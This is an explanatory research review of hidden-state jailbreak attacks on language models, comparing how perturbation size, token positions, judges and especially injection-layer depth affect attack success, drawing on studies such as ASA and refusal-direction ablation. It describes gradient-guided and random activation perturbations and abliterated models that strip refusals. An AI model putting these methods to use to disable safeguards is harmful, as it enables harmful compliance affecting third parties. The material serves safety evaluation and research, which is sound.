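# How layer depth affects the success of hidden-state jailbreak attacks on language models

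## What a hidden-state attack changes inside a model

In a hidden-state attack, someone running a language model on their own hardware changes the numbers it computes between a request and an answer, so that it complies with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks, or ways around refusal, work through the wording of the prompt, but a hidden-state attack can leave the wording unchanged. The attacker lets the model process the request up to some point, changes the intermediate result, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.

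Language models compute in a stack of layers, 24 in a small recent model and 96 in GPT-3, and an attacker has to choose where in the stack to interfere. An attack that works well at one depth can fail at another. The reason involves what a layer does and what refusal training changes.

### From a request to the next token

gpt-oss-120b is a language model whose weights (the learned numbers that define it) anyone can download, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions. When a user types a question, software first wraps it in a chat format, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. A tokenizer then cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called an embedding, which is a list of 2,880 numbers.

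Each token position has its own vector, which starts as the original embedding. The 36 layers change this vector only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Each layer adds twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at the end of a question comes to reflect the words before it. Its MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then transforms what has gathered at that one position. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, set this out in two equations, which in slightly different notation are:

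$$\tilde h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{attn}^l\big(h_1^{\,l-1},\dots,h_i^{\,l-1}\big), \qquad h_i^{\,l} = \tilde h_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{mlp}^l\big(\tilde h_i^{\,l}\big)$$

The vector $h_i^{\,l}$ is the hidden state, or activation, at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $h_i^{\,0}$ is the embedding. In gpt-oss-120b, each MLP has 128 experts and a router picks four for each token, but the model still adds their output to the stream. Before each attention or MLP step, the model rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size and leaves the stream itself unchanged.

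After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position once more and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. This produces one score, called a logit, for each of the 201,088 vocabulary entries. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a vector added to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. This is true whether a layer or an attacker added the vector.

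Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) observe in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that an ordinary chat model must decide whether to refuse while processing the prompt, before it produces its first response token. Reasoning models, such as gpt-oss, first write a long chain of thought. In four open reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the text of that chain removed much of the variation in whether the model finally refused. Refusal in those models is therefore located partly at positions in the text, as well as at particular layers.

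### What refusal training is meant to do

A model trained on large amounts of text can continue a harmful request much as it would any other. Developers then train it further to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of this training in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They paired each harmful prompt with one harmless and one harmful completion, then trained the model toward the first and away from the second. They used a separate set of benign conversations to preserve its general behavior. Commercial methods are more elaborate. OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers, and Meta combined several stages of fine-tuning for the Llama 3.2 models that Winninger and colleagues studied.

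In all of these, the developer scores the model's output text. By that standard the training works quite well. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on known jailbreak prompts, between 97.9% and 99.3% of its outputs, depending on the category, were rated not unsafe. But the usual training objective has no term for how the model should behave if someone alters its hidden states while it generates text, because nobody alters them during ordinary training.

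Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, hypothesize that models have this weakness because alignment methods mostly reshape the output distribution and do little to restructure the representations underneath. Citing earlier research, Sheshadri and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning as largely suppressing unwanted capabilities while leaving them in the weights. If so, an attacker can stop the suppression from taking effect without teaching the model anything. But changing the hidden states can't bring out knowledge that the weights never acquired, which is why it matters that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data.

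### The attack as a cut between two halves

Choose a layer $l$. Everything up to and including that layer is one function, $f_l$, which takes text and returns hidden states. Everything after it is a second function, $g_l$, which takes hidden states and returns probabilities for the next token. Run in sequence, the two are simply the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a language model in this way, and so does Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, with the labels "before" and "after". A hidden-state attack adds a perturbation $d$ at the cut:

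$$g_l\big(f_l(x)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; g_l\big(f_l(x) + d\big)$$

The attack leaves the request $x$ and the weights unchanged and adds a perturbation $d$ to the hidden state $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, the injection layer. Since $f_l(x)$ holds one vector for every token position, $d$ does too, with zeros at positions the attacker leaves alone. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt positions, while Gu and colleagues perturb the hidden state anew before each token of the answer. Gu and colleagues found that the output distribution drifted further from the unperturbed one as the answer grew longer. A result for one layer can therefore depend on which positions the experimenter perturbed and for how long.

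What the attacker wants from $d$ fits in one line. With $y^{*}$ standing for a compliant answer and $\varepsilon$ for a limit on size, the problem is

$$\max_{d}\; \log p\big(y^{*} \mid g_l(f_l(x)+d)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker looks for the perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ that makes the compliant answer most probable. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a variant of this objective that raises the probability of the harmful completion and lowers that of the harmless one at the same time.

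Without a limit on the perturbation's size, an attacker could overwhelm the hidden state, and the outcome would reveal little about the model's safeguards. Very large perturbations also tend to ruin the text. Gu and colleagues report that leaving out the step that matches a perturbation to the statistics of the hidden state can produce degenerate output. It is more difficult to define equally large perturbations at two different layers, and to define a successful attack.

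The formula describes only an optimized perturbation, which the attacker computes from the model's gradients to achieve a stated goal. A random perturbation is a vector drawn at random and scaled to a chosen size, so it contains no information about refusal. A fixed-direction perturbation uses a vector that the attacker computes once and reuses for every request. This is most often the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the usual form of this method, in which the experimenter adds a scaled copy of the vector at every token position to induce refusal and subtracts it to induce compliance.

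Optimized, fixed-direction and random perturbations test different things, so their results aren't interchangeable. An optimized perturbation comes closest to the worst case. Success with a fixed direction is evidence that many refusals share one feature. Random perturbations measure how easily refusal breaks under changes that weren't designed to break it. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports that steering in a random direction raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%.

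Fort suggests that hidden states give an attacker much more room than words do because they can carry far more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 201,088 gives less than 18 bits of control. A single vector of 2,880 numbers, at 16 bits each, nominally gives 46,080, though Fort notes that a model probably doesn't use all that precision. In a model with 70 million parameters, Fort had to control about eight input tokens to dictate one output token exactly when swapping tokens, but only about a twenty-fourth of one token's activations when editing the vectors. After Fort adjusted for the different sizes of the two spaces, the methods came within a factor of two of each other. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the number of values an attacker can change, and much less from the influence of each one. Fort forced exact strings out of fairly small models by perturbing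 activations right after the embedding layer, so the result may plausibly extend to refusal at greater depth, but these experiments don't show that it does.

### Who can do this

Hidden-state attacks generally need direct access to the inference process or to the hidden states, according to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). People using a hosted chatbot lack that access because they only send and receive text, but the company serving the model has it, as does anyone who has downloaded open weights. Fort adds that some retrieval systems feed encoded documents directly to a model as vectors, and some image-and-text models do the same with pictures. Whoever controls such a pipeline can reach the activations without having the model itself.

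Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can neither add further mitigations nor revoke access, as OpenAI notes in its model card. OpenAI is concerned there with fine-tuning, but the same is true of hidden-state attacks, which take less computation because they need no retraining. A fixed-direction attack is also easy to share. Since the direction is the same for every request, a user can build its removal into the weights and upload the altered model. Such models are commonly called "abliterated". Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names, and that some of them have millions of downloads.

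Hidden-state attacks are more dangerous when the model can take actions as well as produce text. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, removed the refusal direction from a model that could plan and use tools, and the resulting agent could complete harmful tasks. Siu, Wang and colleagues (December 2026), in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, tested refusal steering, a fixed-direction method, on four families of open-weight models with quite different architectures, using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for tool-using agents. Steering reduced refusal rates from between 29% and 85% to between 0% and 3%.

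At least one model, at the bottom of that first range, did not refuse most of the harmful tasks even before steering. The more worrying finding is that general knowledge and the accuracy of function calls stayed largely intact after steering. A crude enough disturbance also stops refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, which would leave the agent useless to an attacker. The steered gpt-oss-120b completed up to 73% of harmful tasks. Three of the four families even kept their resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

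### What changes with depth

The formula for the attack looks the same at every layer, but $g_l$ does not. In gpt-oss-120b a perturbation after layer 6 has 30 layers still to pass through, and one after layer 33 has three. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can write down what this means. Let $\Delta w^{k}$ be the change in what layer $k$ adds at the final position, compared with the undisturbed run, and let $L$ be the number of layers. The final hidden state then shifts by

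$$\Delta h^{L} = d + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \Delta w^{k}$$

where $d$ now means the part of the perturbation at that position. The first term is the attacker's own vector, carried along to the end. The sum is the response of the later layers, and it contains all the help an attacker can get from the model's own computation. Each step up the stack removes a term. With $l = L$ the sum is empty and only $d$ remains, to be normalized and turned into logits. A perturbation at any earlier position then has no effect on the token being chosen, because no attention step is left to carry it across.

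This description covers one token at a time. After the software picks a token, it feeds that token back through all the layers, starting with the first, so even an intervention at a very late layer can affect the rest of an answer through the text already produced.

An early perturbation passes through more layers, which could amplify or erase it, including any that have yet to contribute to the refusal. A late perturbation passes through fewer layers, so there is less opportunity for them to strengthen or counteract it. Finding out which effect is larger at a given depth requires measurement, because it can't be derived from the algebra.

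## How attacks at different layers can be compared fairly

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector of length 10 after layer 4 of a 32-layer model, repeats the test after layer 28, and finds that the attack works twice as often at layer 4. Layer 4 may well be more vulnerable, but other factors could also contribute to the gap. Hidden states are usually much shorter at layer 4, so the same vector disturbs the model more there. The software that judged the answers may have made more mistakes at one layer than the other. With 100 prompts and a single random vector, part of the gap could also be due to chance.

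### Hidden states get longer with depth

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for why the residual stream grows. If $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the sum typically has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, or 5.7 after 32 layers. The next layer must add a vector of roughly that length to matter as much as all the earlier layers combined, so the additions tend to grow too.

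Measured growth in hidden-state length varies a lot. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, say it often reaches several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports smaller factors over the layers it covers: 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Growth is also uneven across layers. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lengthen quickly in the early layers, level off in the middle and lengthen sharply near the output. The profile is similar for harmful and harmless prompts, so length alone probably carries little information about refusal. *Angular Steering* (2025) found roughly exponential growth in every model it tested, with different patterns even within one model family.

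A fixed absolute limit on the perturbation therefore allows a bigger push at early layers, relative to the hidden state. With growth of 4.4 times, a vector that is 44% as long as the hidden state at the start of the range is only 10% as long at the end. This helps an early attack until the push is large enough to ruin the text. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that large fixed coefficients applied at early layers of Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A fixed limit can make early layers look either more vulnerable than they are or too fragile to attack usefully.

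Hidden-state lengths can differ even more between models. At the middle layer, *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measured average lengths of 267.1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10.4 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. A vector of length 9.4 would be as long as the average Llama hidden state but less than 4% as long as the Qwen one. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) reports a length of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model compressed to 4 bits per weight, against about 50 in uncompressed models, and attributes the difference to the compression. A vector's absolute size therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the length of the hidden state.

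### Relative size and the angle it produces

The usual remedy is to fix the relative perturbation size, $r = \lVert d\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$. Because each attention or MLP step works on a normalized copy of the stream, $h+d$ and $10(h+d)$ give it practically the same input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) draws the consequence that the next block's computation depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its scale. What the next layer mostly sees of an attack is therefore a turn. If $d$ is perpendicular to $h$, the angle $\theta$ of that turn satisfies

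$$\tan\theta = r$$

so a relative size of 0.1 turns the hidden state by about 6 degrees, 0.5 by 27, 1 by 45 and 2 by 63.

The length of the hidden state still matters somewhat, because lengthening it reduces the relative effect of whatever later layers add. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared interventions that turned hidden states by the same amount but left them with different lengths. When the interventions were strong, allowing a modest increase in length cut perplexity (how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the intended effect.

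Comparisons also depend on which hidden-state length is used to normalize an attack's strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to each token's own hidden state, while *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports strength relative to the typical length at the layer. These lengths can differ because the first token of a prompt often has an extremely long hidden state. Three-quarters of the way up Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of the length was 7.2% of its mean across final prompt tokens, but 478.8% across all prompt tokens. An experimenter who includes the first token in the average will overestimate the typical length and perturb every other token too strongly. The size of that error can change from layer to layer.

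### The normalization in the Activation Steering Attack

Gu and colleagues call their method the Activation Steering Attack, or ASA, and it handles size automatically. In its basic form, they draw a random vector $\delta$ and rescale it so that its entries have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the entries of the hidden state $h$:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta-\mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

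They then add $\delta'$ to $h$. This fixes the length of the perturbation exactly. For any vector with $n$ entries, the average squared entry is the squared mean plus the variance, so

$$\lVert \delta'\rVert^2 = n\big(\mu(h)^2+\sigma(h)^2\big) = \lVert h\rVert^2$$

The perturbation is as long as the hidden state itself, which makes the relative size 1 at every layer of every model.

For example, $h = (1,-1,3,1)$ has mean 1, variance 2 and squared length $1+1+9+1 = 12 = 4(1+2)$. If the random draw is $(0,0,-1,1)$, standardizing it and matching its mean and variance to those of $h$ gives $\delta' = (1,1,-1,3)$, whose squared length is also 12. The two vectors happen to be perpendicular, so the perturbed state $(2,0,2,4)$ has squared length 24 and points 45 degrees away from $h$. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so a random vector is almost always close to perpendicular to the state,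 provided the mean of the entries is small compared with their spread. In practice, ASA therefore rotates the state by about 45 degrees.

ASA's perturbations are as long as the hidden states they disturb, so they aren't small in the ordinary sense, although Gu and colleagues describe them that way. They are matched to the statistics of the hidden state, which is useful for comparing layers. In the *Rule vs. Consequence* experiments, the size of the perturbation relative to the hidden state was between 0.09 and 0.14. *The Rogue Scalpel* used random vectors between 0.25 and 2 times the average hidden-state length at the layer. ASA's results are evidence about large random perturbations and don't show that a small one would break refusal.

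The normalization probably also explains why leaving it out had opposite effects on two models. When Gu and colleagues did so, the average perplexity of the perturbed answers rose from about 702 to about 623,000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but fell slightly, from 7.8 to 6.5, for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama's unperturbed answers already scored 886, which is strangely high, so only the comparison is informative. A raw random vector with unit variance has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 for this Llama model's 4,096-entry hidden states and 60 for this Qwen model's 3,584-entry ones. Relative to the middle-layer lengths in *Steering Under Compression*, the raw vector's size is nearly 7 in Llama and about 0.2 in Qwen. Normalization would therefore shrink the perturbation in Llama and enlarge it in Qwen, which fits the direction of both changes.

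Even when perturbations have the same relative size at every layer, the ranking of layers may depend on the size chosen. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random vectors at different layers of LLaMA-2-7B and measured how far the hidden state drifted from its unperturbed value, as a fraction of its length. At a relative size of 0.01, later layers amplified perturbations from early layers and mostly shrank those from middle and late layers. At 0.0001, they amplified perturbations from every layer shown. The study measured drift rather than refusal, and ASA's perturbations are 100 times larger than the larger of these two sizes. Still, the difference between the two results is a good reason to test several sizes before naming a most vulnerable layer.

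### Equal length, unequal vectors

Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects. In one comparison on a Qwen model, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescaled several directions to equal length. On a scale normalized to the effect of patching the activations at all layers, a random direction scored 0.175, the steering vector for the target task 0.544, and a steering vector for a different task 0.665. A fair comparison of layers therefore needs the same type and relative size of perturbation at each one. The result is also a reason for caution about fixed directions, since the vector for the target task did no better than the one for a different task.

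Some experiments compare layers using perturbations that have about the same effect on a probe, even if their lengths differ. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains a probe at each layer to estimate how likely the model is to treat a request as malicious, then uses the smallest perturbation that lowers this estimate to 0.01%. This tests how much an attacker gains at each depth by hiding the harmfulness that a probe can detect there, and the result depends on how good the probe is.

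Another option is to compare attacks that do equal damage to the model's capabilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* plots the change in behavior against the loss of capability, so a reader can see how much an intervention achieves at a given loss. This is arguably the most relevant comparison for attacks, since an attacker wants a compliant model that still works. But it requires many more runs, because each layer has to be tested at a range of strengths. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that the best strength varied considerably between layers, so a test at only one strength can easily favor some layers over others.

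### Positions and duration

Studies also differ in which token positions they change. *Rule vs. Consequence* changes the hidden state only at the final prompt token, and *Steering Under Compression* changes it at the latest token in each generation step. *The Rogue Scalpel* changes both prompt and response positions but skips the chat format's special markers; skipping them made the output more coherent. If 100 positions each receive a vector of the same length, the total perturbation is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as long as one at a single position, even though the relative size per token is unchanged.

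The effect of an attack's depth depends on how long the attack lasts. If an attack alters only the prompt's hidden states after layer 6, attention in every later layer reads the altered positions each time the model generates another token. The same attack after the last layer can directly influence only the first response token, because no attention steps remain. Prompt-only tests therefore put late-layer attacks at a disadvantage unrelated to where refusal happens. Repeating the attack at every response token removes much of this disadvantage.

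Gu and colleagues found that both of their summary success rates rose as the perturbed answers got longer, though the rates fluctuated more in base models, which have had no safety training. Comparing a 50-token attack at one layer with a 20-token attack at another would therefore confound the effect of length with the effect of depth.

### Three ways to count success

Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if the attack on request $i$ at layer $l$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Gu and colleagues define three success rates over $N$ requests:

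$$\mathrm{LASR}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{(l)}, \qquad \mathrm{PASR} = \max_{l}\,\mathrm{LASR}(l), \qquad \mathrm{MASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{l} A_i^{(l)}$$

Layer-wise success (LASR) is the ordinary attack success rate at one layer. Peak-layer success (PASR) is the highest of those rates, and max-layer success (MASR) is the share of requests on which the attack works at one or more layers. Only LASR describes how vulnerability changes with depth.

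Max-layer success can be very high when every single layer is fairly robust. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working at each of 32 layers, independently. The chance that it works somewhere is

$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$$

Gu and colleagues found that many of the same requests succeed at several layers. This overlap makes max-layer success less inflated than it would be if layers failed independently, in which case a score of 97% could describe a model where no layer fails more than one time in ten. The remaining inflation can still be large. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random ASA scored 0.96 by max-layer success and 0.41 at the peak layer. The 0.96 is a fair estimate for an attacker who can try every layer and recognize a useful answer, but it doesn't show which layers are weak.

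Peak-layer success has a milder version of the same problem. With 100 requests and a true success rate of 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If 32 layers all had that true rate and their errors were independent, the highest measured rate would typically be around 50%, and a flat profile would appear to have a peak. Choosing the peak layer on one set of requests and measuring its success on another avoids this.

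### What counts as an answer

The oldest automatic test searches the output for refusal phrases and counts anything without one as a success. Gibberish caused by the perturbation contains no refusal phrase, so it also counts as a success. In a test by Xu and colleagues on Llama-2-13B-Chat, an attack with optimized vectors in the embedding space succeeded on 74% of requests by keyword matching, but GPT-4 rated only 28% of the answers as useful and found language flaws in 68%. Their own attack scored 100% by keyword matching and 98% on usefulness, so it led by 26 points on the first measure and 70 on the second.

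Keyword matching can badly distort comparisons between layers because it can count broken text as a successful attack. The share of broken text may change with depth, and late-layer perturbations can cause the output to collapse, which would look like a vulnerability. Both Gu and colleagues and *The Rogue Scalpel* instruct their judges to count nonsense as safe, which is the better rule for measuring useful compliance.

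Language models used as judges also make mistakes. Gu and colleagues compared three of them with human labels on 100 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. QwQ-32B agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, DeepSeek-v3 69% and GPT-4 62%. Other tests found higher agreement for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues reported 86.5%, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reported 88%, compared with 95% among three expert annotators. A judge's accuracy seems to depend heavily on its prompt and the answers it assesses.

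Suppose the judge is right 79% of the time on both safe and harmful answers. A true success rate $p$ would then be measured as $0.21 + 0.58p$. Layers with true rates of 20% and 60% would score about 33% and 56%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 23. The real errors are unlikely to be so symmetric. Gu and colleagues measured very low success on several aligned models without any attack, so their judge evidently doesn't often mistake a plain refusal for compliance. A different pattern of errors would distort the profile of success across layers differently, particularly if the pattern varies with the layer.

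*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most pessimistic study of judges, collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, nearly all from prompt-based attacks. The human labelers agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases. On balanced samples, other common judges did little better than chance. False positives also accumulate when an experimenter counts any success over many attempts, as max-layer success does. With a 5% false-positive rate at each layer and independent errors, testing 32 layers would give an entirely robust model a score of 81%. The study recommends multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. To compare layers, the experimenter would have to measure that precision separately at different depths.

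### Luck in the choice of vector

The choice of random vector is a further source of error in random attacks. Gu and colleagues repeated ASA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three random seeds and got peak-layer success rates of 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65. The base version of the same model scored 0.66, 0.60 and 0.55 with those seeds. They consider the variability modest, but it is large enough to reverse a conclusion. With the first seed, which was used for the main results, safety training appears to reduce peak-layer success considerably, while with the third the safety-trained model does worse than the base model. Max-layer success barely changed, staying between 0.92 and 0.98 for the safety-trained model, perhaps because it was already close to its ceiling.

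*The Rogue Scalpel* averages over 1,000 random directions, which deals with this problem much better. Its layer comparison has a different weakness, as a checklist of the conditions makes clear:

| Condition to check | Gu and colleagues, random ASA | *The Rogue Scalpel*, random steering |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size at each layer | 1 | 0.25 to 2, using the layer's average length |
| Positions perturbed | Every response token | Prompt and response, without special markers |
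| Depths planned | All layers | One third, one half and two thirds |
| Random vectors | One seed; three in a check on two models | 1,000 |
| Requests in the layer comparison | 100 | 1 |
| Treatment of nonsense | Safe | Safe |
| Judge against human labels | 79% accuracy | 94% precision on harmful answers |
| Check for general damage | Perplexity of the answers | MMLU accuracy |

Gu and colleagues tested many requests with few random vectors, so a peak in their ASA profile could partly reflect the vectors used. *The Rogue Scalpel* compared layers using many vectors on a single request, so a peak in its results could reflect that request. A range of depths on which both studies agree is therefore more reliable than the exact peak layer from either one.

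## Attack success measured layer by layer

Gu and colleagues ran ASA on every layer of 12 open-weight models, 432 layers in total. The models were the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, along with Llama-2-13B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and four reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The attack on each layer used the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and QwQ-32B judged the resulting 43,200 answers.

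### Random vectors at every layer

The basic version of ASA adds a random vector with the same length as the hidden state. The safety-trained models in the three pairs complied with very few requests without an attack, but under attack their compliance rates came much closer to those of their base versions. At its peak layer, random ASA succeeded on 45% of requests for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 41% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 55% and 69% for the base versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat was the most resistant of the eight ordinary models. The reasoning models complied fairly often even without an attack, so there were fewer refusals for a perturbation to overturn.

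For a closer look at where the weak layers are, Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 successful attacks into a benchmark called ASABench. They included a case only if the judge confirmed that a safe answer had become unsafe. They then ran random ASA on a held-out 40% of the benchmark and recorded the peak layer of six models, with the success rates at the nearest layers on either side:

| Model | Peak layer | Relative depth | Success just before | Success at peak | Success just after |
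|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 27 of 28 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.44 | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23 of 32 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

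The layer numbers apparently start at zero, since layer 27 is the last layer of the base Qwen model. Counting from one would add 0.03 or 0.04 to each relative depth, which is too little to matter.

In all three safety-trained models, attack success peaks between about a third and just over half of the way up the layer stack. In each pair, the peak comes earlier in the safety-trained version than in the base version, by 0.19 to 0.46 of the stack. Three pairs are too few to rule out chance, since all three would shift in the same direction one time in four even if safety training had no effect on the location of the peak.

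The base models may need separate treatment because nobody has trained them to refuse. A base model can give a "safe" answer by rambling or by continuing the prompt with something irrelevant, so a successful attack may change the subject of the text without breaking a refusal. The base Qwen model is the clearest candidate for this explanation because its attack success peaks at the last layer, where a random vector goes straight into the final normalization and the logits.

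The exact peak layers deserve little weight. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate is 0.35 at layer 17 and on both sides of it, so the peak is one point on a plateau. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the success rate rises 3 points before the peak and falls 7 points after it, and these differences are about the size of the standard error for 100 requests. Only Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct shows a change that looks larger than noise, a 16-point rise just before the peak. Gu and colleagues also don't report whether the peak moved when they changed the random seed.

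The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked, which should push the success rates in the table up. Still, the peaks for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (0.36) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.35) are a little lower than the 0.45 and 0.41 in the main experiment. A different set of requests and new random draws could explain the drop. Whatever the reason, the table is better evidence of where models are weak than of how often an attack succeeds.

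### One step of gradient information

Gu and colleagues also tested a directed version of the attack. For each request and layer, they computed the gradient of the model's loss on a compliant opening with respect to the hidden state, and used the signs of that gradient in place of the random vector. They applied the same normalization, so the relative size was still 1. The perturbation is only weakly optimized, because they took a single step without checking whether another would do better.

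The table compares the two versions on the four models for which they report both. "Any layer" is max-layer success.

| Model | Random, peak layer | Gradient, peak layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

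The gradient helps most on the two safety-trained models, where peak success rises by 29 and 41 points. It rises by 18 points on one base model and falls by 5 on the other. Gu and colleagues attribute the strength of the gradient to safety training. A safety-trained model assigns harmful text a high loss, so the gradient of that loss carries more information about how to undo the training.

The directed attack, which uses the gradient, also has more of its successes concentrated at one layer. With random vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the peak layer accounts for 41 of the 96 requests on which the attack succeeds at one or more layers. That is 43%, somewhat less than the majority Gu and colleagues describe. With the gradient, the peak layer accounts for 82 of 99. An attacker using random vectors on this model therefore gains a lot from trying many layers, while one using the gradient could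 pick a single good layer and lose little. The published results show how often the gradient attack succeeds at its peak layer but not which layer that is, so they don't show whether a directed attack works best at the same depth as a random one.

The attack's success seems to depend heavily on the gradient's direction. When Gu and colleagues computed the gradient for a refusal instead of a compliant opening, peak success fell from 0.74 to 0.28 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.82 to 0.49 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though 0.49 is still at least as high as random noise achieves on Llama. It is less certain why the attack works. The printed formula adds the gradient of the loss, which to a first approximation should make the target text less likely. The results fit better if the formula is missing a minus sign, but the paper doesn't settle this.

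A smaller experiment supports the first half of that reading. On 20 samples from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, Gu and colleagues added different mixtures of a gradient vector and a random vector, and plotted the model's loss for each mixture. The loss surface curved much more sharply along the gradient than along the random direction. Since this was a base model, the result is about sensitivity in general, not refusal specifically.

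### Many random vectors at a few depths

*The Rogue Scalpel* compares layers using 1,000 random vectors on a single request about making a weapon, with Qwen3-8B as the judge. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance was highest at layer 16 of 32 and dropped sharply at later layers. The paper describes middle and early layers as more vulnerable.

*The Rogue Scalpel* and ASA use different methods, but their peaks for the same model are only one layer apart. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because *The Rogue Scalpel* planned to test only three depths, which are layers 10, 16 and 21 in a 32-layer model. With those options, a broad peak anywhere near the middle would show up as layer 16. The test also provides little information about the first or last quarter of the layers.

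Using a single request is a bigger limitation, because compliance varies widely between requests. When the experimenters tested all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench at half depth, average compliance on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.1% for economic harm and for sexual content to 13% for fraud and deception. The effect of depth may well differ between requests too.

Across the whole benchmark, random steering at half depth made Llama-3.1-8B comply in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. The experimenters chose a steering strength for each model that left its general abilities mostly intact; Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%. A February 2026 revision of the study gives an overall range of 1% to 13% for random steering, down from 2% to 27% in the earlier version, although Llama still complied with the weapon request in 18% of cases at the highest strength.

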